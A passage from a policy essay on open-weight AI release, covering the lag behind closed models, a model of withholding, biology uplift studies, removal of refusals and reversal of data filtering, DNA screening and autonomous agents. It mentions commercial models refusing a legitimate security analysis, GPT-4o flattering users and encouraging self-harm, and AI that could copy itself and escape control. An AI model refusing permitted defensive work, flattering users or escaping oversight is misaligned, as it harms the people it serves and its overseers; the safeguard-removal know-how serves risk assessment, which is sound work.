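All these lags are measured from when a closed model becomes available to customers or selected partners. Its developer may have had the capability for months before then, and could use that time to warn people.

### The lag beside the historical cases

Open models do not meet the condition that a tool's abilities stay stable for years. In July, the open model that was best at hacking could not take full control of a target in any of 41 tests. By September, people could download one that built complete exploits. These results came from different tests, but anyone who had planned their defences around the July result would soon have had to start again.

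A lag of about six months also looks very short compared with how long earlier defences took. Working defences against spam, worms and public hacking tools took about 14 to 21 years, or 28 to 42 times the six-month lag. The police were faster at getting round encrypted messaging apps, but still needed about four years, or eight times the lag.

Some parts of adaptation were much faster. In 2021 software makers took an average of 52 days to fix flaws reported by Google's Project Zero, so a maker can write many patches within a lag of 4 to 7 months. Installing them takes longer. The patches against WannaCry, the BlueKeep exploit and Slammer had been out for two to six months when attackers struck, and many machines were still vulnerable. These cases are some of the most relevant precedents for the lag, because people knew about the threat and had about that long to apply an available remedy.

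The comparison with the longer periods is less exact because they start at a different point. The historical periods begin when a tool or its misuse was already widespread, whereas the open-model lag ends at roughly that point, when the weights are released. The lag therefore gives defenders a head start that the inventors of spam filters never had. Defenders can keep adapting after the release, though people may suffer harm in the meantime.

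Not everybody gets an open model's abilities on the day of its release, either. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. Neither small-time criminals nor small hospitals own that much hardware.

The lag also restarts each time closed models gain a new ability, which gives defenders another head start, but they may still be preparing for the last one. If a new dangerous ability appeared every six months and each took two years to prepare for, defenders would always be preparing for four at once. General precautions, such as offline backups and limits on what each user can access, would reduce this burden because they help against many kinds of attack.

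Meanwhile, defenders can use closed models stronger than any that attackers can download. According to Fasano and colleagues, the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3 appeared. In the past, defenders seldom had such an advantage, but they lose it if the closed model refuses their requests. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open models. Its staff asked commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, and Commey reports that the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

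AI may speed up repair as well, in which case the historical periods would overstate how long adaptation takes. But it also speeds up attacks on users who are still waiting for the repair. In a controlled test by Epoch, GLM-5.3 used Firefox patches that had not yet reached users to build working exploits for the flaws being fixed. It did this for six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A patch that an AI model writes in an hour can therefore put users at risk if it takes weeks to reach them.

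### A model of withholding

A developer that withholds a model cannot stop others from publishing a similar one. Commey built a mathematical model to work out when withholding still does more good than harm. The developer can keep its model closed, give it to selected defenders before publishing it, publish it with safeguards, or publish it with few restrictions.

When sophisticated attackers, such as governments and organised criminals, can't download a model, they can look for a substitute by stealing one, training one on another model's answers or waiting for a rival's release. Defenders, who are scattered across many organisations, look for substitutes too. Opportunistic attackers mostly have to wait until somebody offers an easy download.

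Commey ranks the options by their total value to society:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here *b* is the benefit at time *t*, *H* is the harm, and *ρ* is a discount rate that gives later effects less weight. The harm grows as attackers' abilities increasingly exceed defenders', and it also includes opportunistic misuse. *I* is a one-off loss, which is larger for open releases because nobody can undo them. Safeguards deter some opportunistic attackers but also hinder defenders.

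The main result is that withholding a model delays defenders more than the sophisticated attackers it is meant to stop if those attackers find substitutes faster. If attackers find substitutes at rate *λ*(S) and defenders at rate *λ*(D), their average waits are 1/*λ*(S) and 1/*λ*(D) years, so the result holds when *λ*(S) is greater than *λ*(D). The chance that a group with rate *λ* still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt), and a release helps only groups that have none.

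In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers find substitutes at a yearly rate *λ*(S) of 0.95, and defenders at a rate *λ*(D) of 0.70. After one year, 39 percent of sophisticated attackers and 50 percent of defenders would still lack a substitute, so a release would help a larger share of defenders. But it would also help nearly all the opportunistic attackers, who have no other source. Faster substitution by sophisticated attackers is therefore not enough to justify a release.

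The model also shows when giving defenders early access works. They need to finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If they deploy at rate *μ* and get the model *τ* years early, the chance of success is

μ ÷ (μ + λ(S)) × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ(S))τ)].

Suppose defenders need two years on average (*μ* = 0.5), attackers need three months (*λ*(S) = 4), and the head start lasts one year. The first part is 0.5 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 0.111 and the second is 1 − e^(−4.5) ≈ 0.989, so the chance of success is 11 percent. Extending the head start forever would barely raise that chance, because attackers would still find a substitute first about 89 percent of the time. If defenders could deploy in a month on average (*μ* = 12), with the original one-year head start, the chance would be 75 percent. In this example, speeding up the defenders helps far more than extending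 the official head start.

Commey compared the four options under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 44 percent of them, early access for defenders in 31 percent, keeping the model closed in 18 percent and publishing with few restrictions in 7 percent. These shares depend on how much the assumptions are allowed to vary, so they are not the odds that each policy is right. Keeping the model closed came out best in 8 percent of cases with a narrower range of assumptions and 32 percent with a wider one. Nobody has measured the most important inputs, and AISI's lag is not a substitute for *λ*(S), because a determined government may obtain a model long before anyone publishes one.

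### Two readings of a short lag

Some people conclude from the short lag that restriction gains little. If someone else will publish a comparable model in a few months, a developer that withholds its own delays access only by those months, and scattered defenders can't use the model in the meantime. On this view, effort should go into resilience, as Kapoor and Narayanan propose.

Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI and defends open models, saw GLM-5.3 as a test of this view. More than a month after its release, he found little public evidence of new harm, and he argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. A wave of serious vulnerabilities followed, which some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it, and he doubts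 that "fine" is the right word for the expensive repairs ahead.

The October wave is weak evidence against open models because it included critical flaws in the programming language PHP that, according to an October 2026 article in The Next Web, researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models. The quiet after GLM-5.3's release also does little to show that a leak in April would have been harmless. By September defenders had spent about five months looking for flaws with Mythos Preview, and a leak in April would have given attackers the same ability before most of that work was done.

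That supports the opposite view, that a short lag makes each month more valuable because defences are unready. AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, and Anthropic's count of 10,000 vulnerabilities suggests that defenders can do a lot in that time. But the count covers flaws found, and many may still lack a patch or have one that owners haven't installed.

Toner accepts much of both readings, which conflict less than they seem to. She opposes indefinite efforts to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, but she values the delay before open models catch up and wants governments to use it urgently. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, likewise list society's resilience among four factors that should determine how much risk is acceptable in an open release.

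An extra month to prepare helps some defenders much more than others. In April 2026, Mozilla was repairing Firefox so quickly that another month before attackers had a comparable model could have protected many users. A hospital that already has more updates than its staff can test would gain almost nothing from the extra month unless someone also paid for people to install them.

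## Harms too large to learn from by experience

A hospital that installs an update too late may have to cancel appointments and rebuild its computers, but it can prepare better for the next attack. Society had similar chances to learn from its mistakes in all the historical cases. An engineered pandemic might kill millions of people before society got such a chance. Even Hugh Zhang, who cited Photoshop to show that society adapts to deceptive technologies, wanted to restrict destructive ones.

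### Two technologies with the same expected harm

Suppose two technologies each kill an average of 100,000 people a year. The first kills them one at a time, in separate accidents. The second has a 1 in 300 chance each year of causing a pandemic that kills 30 million people, and otherwise does no harm. That death toll is near the higher estimates of deaths from COVID-19.

| | Many small losses | Rare catastrophe |
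|---|---|---|
| Average deaths per year | 100,000 | 30 million ÷ 300 = 100,000 |
| Deaths in the first incident | 1 | 30 million |
| Chance of 30 years without a death | Practically none | 90 percent |
| Effect of a defence that halves the risk | Deaths fall by about 50,000 in the first year | Chance of 30 quiet years rises to 95 percent |

With the first technology, a government can try a safety measure for a year, count the deaths and keep the measure if it works. With the second, a government that halves the risk and one that does nothing will most likely both go 30 years without a pandemic. Observers would need about 900 such years to say with 95 percent confidence that the yearly chance was below 1 in 300.

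*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns against treating the absence so far of catastrophic misuse of open models as evidence of safety. Each year without such misuse is some evidence, but very weak evidence about a risk this rare.

People can also learn from near misses, exercises and natural pandemics. But they mostly have to test a particular AI model to find out whether it makes an attack more likely. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe (reported in James Zhang, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026).

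### How much models help novices

Biological weapons are the usual example of a harm too large for society to learn from by experience. The worry is that AI models could give many more people the knowledge to make them.

The largest public trial of this took place in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. A virus used in gene therapy stood in for a dangerous one. All the participants could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants any techniques or told them which materials to choose.

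Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The models seemed to help more with individual steps. For example, 69 percent of those with models succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, though that difference could be due to chance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

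Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect, even a doubling of the success rate. Most participants were undergraduates working alone, and a determined group could take longer than the trial's eight weeks. But the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory, which a terrorist would have to find.

Models helped far more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with a time limit of up to 13 hours. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. About 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

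These results fit together if the models of 2025 could supply much of an expert's knowledge but little of the practical skill. But both studies are now out of date. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of tests for how models handle biological requests, cites evidence that Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. The model did not cross Anthropic's threshold for helping experts develop new ones. In February 2026, however, Anthropic had already warned, in discussing the earlier Opus 4.6, that it might soon be difficult or impossible to rule out that its models had reached the next threshold. Both Claude models are closed, but if open models lag as little in biology as AISI found they do in hacking, an open model with similar abilities may be only months away.

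### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Developers had usually tested whether an open model refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about what it can do once someone removes the refusals. Before the release, OpenAI instead tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible, as an attacker might (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

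They imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it rarely refused one. Then they trained it to search the web and solve biology problems, including finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Finally, they compared the modified model with other models.

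The modified gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and about as well on a set of outside tests. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Even after the extra training, gpt-oss was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in procedures. It was generally the best of the open models tested, but usually by a small margin. Wallace and colleagues had not modified the other open models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added to existing open-model capabilities.

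OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached the High level. This is much better evidence than a count of refusals. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* considers audits like this, in which testers can modify the model, one of the two most important safeguards for open releases. But the tests show only what a skilled team could do with the methods of 2025. If someone later finds a better way to train or use gpt-oss, OpenAI can't withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o. After an April 2025 update, outsiders found that GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to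 the previous version. By the time Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading gpt-oss more than 3 million times a month.

Part of OpenAI's case for release was that other open models were nearly as capable. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses similar reasoning for an open model that writes code. Meta found that the model performed no better in biology than comparable open models, including gpt-oss, and concluded that publishing it was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe. That is reasonable for Meta's model. But OpenAI had compared gpt-oss with earlier open models, and gpt-oss then became part of the standard for the next release. The small increases that Bengio and colleagues warned about can add up in this way without any developer appearing reckless.

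### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

If a developer can't stop people from removing a model's refusals, it can try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Before training some of these models, they searched the training text for terms linked to dangerous biology and removed about 9 percent of the documents. In one version, a small AI classifier checked some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

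The filtered models did much worse than the others on questions about dangerous biology and equally well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. But they could still use dangerous information given to them, for example from a web search. A second safeguard reduced this problem, but none of the defences tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied it with documents.

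In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone with the skill and a suitable collection of texts could run the ten thousand steps and undo the safeguard for less than $100. They also tested filtering on models that work with proteins instead of ordinary language. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting how mutations affect viruses, but hardly changed their performance on other proteins. Retraining the largest model on the missing data cost $47 to $79 and restored its ability to predict the effects of viral mutations.

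Newer methods may be harder to undo. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and word fragments from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons. Their largest filtered model was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about one 30th. These figures measure how much capability filtering removed, not how much retraining would restore it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured retraining after both filtering out medical knowledge and suppressing it during training. A model with a billion parameters then needed over 20 times as much retraining to catch up with an unfiltered one as it did after filtering alone.

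Even if the price rose by the same factor, a $100 attack would cost only about $2,000. That would put off a casual user, but it takes only one capable person to restore the knowledge and share the result. The effect also depends on how developers filter. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's training, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear loss of biological ability compared with a similar model trained on the full amount. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole technical field, and doubt that it can easily separate closely related abilities, such as attacking and defending computers.

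### The cost of releasing a more capable model

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that releasing a model that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than keeping such models closed with good safeguards. Most of these deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19.

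The author admits that the estimate is rough. The essay puts the added chance of a pandemic at somewhat more than 0.1 percent a year. At 30 million deaths per pandemic, 0.1 percent gives 30,000 deaths a year, and reaching 100,000 would take about 0.33 percent. The most uncertain part is the number of people who would attempt an attack. One reader objected that terrorists have rarely used the many easier ways to do enormous damage. The author agreed that there are few potential bioterrorists, but thought that a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough to produce probabilities this small.

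At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. The author doubts that publishing the weights, instead of offering the same model as a service, would bring economic benefits that large. The cost would rise as models improved and fall if society built better defences. The author thinks strict screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level of AI ability, but not once AI can help experts design new weapons. Filtering virology out of the training data might cut the risk to a half or a third.

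The author still does not want people to campaign against such releases, because open models help outside researchers study AI safety and make the public more aware of AI. These benefits might reduce an even greater danger, that AI systems escape human control. The author puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 30 percent. Someone who thinks that danger is much smaller, or doubts that open models reduce it, could accept all the other figures and conclude that the model should stay closed.

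### Materials, equipment and skill

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that information is only part of what an attacker needs. AI may make information easier to get, but the attacker still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and acquire skills that are hard to learn from text. Society can step in at each of these points without controlling AI. They suggest better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. They would also ask trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help.

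They compare this with the early internet, which gave anyone access to bomb-making instructions. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that originally would have made it a crime to distribute such instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The comparison supports their point that instructions alone don't make an attack, but it is limited because even a large bomb does not spread from person to person.

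The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues also supports them, since a lack of practical skill held back nearly every participant. But the skill barrier will weaken if models become better at coaching people through the work. Much therefore depends on whether society actually intervenes at the other points.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Many laboratories order custom DNA from manufacturers. These companies are a chokepoint, much like the banks that handled payments for spammers. They can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

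The danger of synthetic DNA became clear in 2002, when scientists used it to make poliovirus. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* that in the mid-2000s private organisations developed screening software for voluntary use. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy with penalties, which takes full effect in October 2027, 25 years after the poliovirus experiment.

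According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), report suspicious orders and keep records for eight years. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must normally run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised. A recipient who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

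The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A terrorist is unlikely to have federal funding, so the policy's benefit depends largely on whether suppliers choose to screen all their customers. Suppliers that sell only to privately funded customers have little reason to pay for screening. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to require screening by every supplier. One such bill, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would apply to all companies selling to American customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis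 Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

Biosecurity experts welcomed the November policy but pointed out other gaps, according to Wang Fang's report in China Science Daily (2026). Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried that the minimum length leaves a loophole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules for machines cover only new ones, and that people can alter microbes without ordering synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that the agency responsible for the standards would get the money to do the work. Gronvall also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

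Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on similar rules. Hopkins (2026) describes these efforts in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* and argues that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep their American customers. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, hopes that more than 80 percent of suppliers will screen both orders and customers by 2030. It also wants 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, according to Monrad and colleagues (2026) in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*.

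Screening software has improved in response to AI. AI can redesign a dangerous protein so that its sequence no longer closely resembles the one on the list. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a test of four programs that their developers had recently updated to catch such redesigns. Two reliably recognised them even in short fragments, and the other two improved after further upgrades. Developers can therefore patch screening software much as they patch other programs, at least against the tricks they know about.

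So society can intervene before a disaster, but slowly. Sender authentication for email took about as long to become compulsory. But Google's rule covered every bulk sender who wanted to reach a Gmail address, while the American DNA policy leaves out many of the buyers who matter most. If an open model able to help novices appears in 2027, it will probably arrive before DNA screening is universal.

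### One model with many uses

Most of the earlier tools did one kind of job. SATAN scanned networks for weaknesses, and Photoshop edited pictures, so network administrators and newspapers could deal with scanners and doctored photographs independently. A capable language model can help with fraud, fake evidence, hacking and biology. OpenAI's testers used the same gpt-oss model to make one version specialized in biology and another specialized in hacking.

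Releasing one open model can test many defences at once. If the model gives attackers new abilities in five fields, and the defenders in each field have a 90 percent chance of being ready, the chance that all five are ready is about 59 percent (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59), assuming the chances are independent. The developer has to weigh all these uses together, because it can't release a model's ability to repair software and reliably withhold its ability to attack software.

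Kapoor and Narayanan's essay discusses a related objection from the journalist Derek Thompson. He argues that general-purpose technologies bring new risks that are hard to predict from past ones, and that AI is especially worrying because even its developers don't know everything their models can do. A developer can test for the dangers it has thought of, as OpenAI did, but the people who download the model may find others.

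Like AI models, personal computers and the internet are general-purpose technologies, which makes them better precedents on this point than any single program. Society coped with both, but worms, spam and online fraud each needed their own defences, and many took more than a decade. Generality also helps defenders, who can use the same model to check code, filter messages and develop vaccines.

### Systems that act on their own

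An image editor does nothing until somebody uses it. Worms acted without further human help, but they followed fixed instructions, so administrators who understood a worm could predict what it would do next. AI agents can choose their next step based on what they find. The open model Kimi K3 has already completed a whole attack on a simulated network this way.

In the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, models working alone often did better than novices using them, because the novices didn't get the best out of the models. This weakens any estimate of risk based on how much a model helps a novice. As agents improve, an attacker may need less skill because the agent does more of the work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on biology tasks that include operating laboratory robots and evading DNA screening. It recommends safeguards against screening evasion in all models, and different levels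 of access for some other abilities. A developer can offer levels of access to a closed model, but not to one that anybody can download. Robots could also make up for some of the lack of manual skill that held back participants in Hong's trial, though an attacker would still need access to a suitably equipped laboratory.

A more autonomous system might also do harm that nobody intended. Police can deter or arrest a criminal who misuses a model, and a bank can close the criminal's account, but these measures work less well if the system is pursuing a goal its user never chose. The developer of a closed model can at least try to shut it down. If an open model could copy itself to new computers and pay for them, people might have to find and stop every copy.

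Toner thinks society is already in the adaptation buffer for models that help novices create known pathogens. She wants governments to use this time for screening, stockpiles of protective equipment, disease monitoring and vaccines that work against many viruses. But she has much less faith that adaptation can protect against systems that escape human control.

The LessWrong essay also treats autonomy as a turning point. It accepts that the benefits of open release might justify 100,000 expected deaths a year, but argues that release would probably do more harm than good once models can sustain and copy themselves, or make AI research about 1.5 times faster. Trial and error works only if people can still correct the system after the first error, which may be impossible once it has escaped their control.
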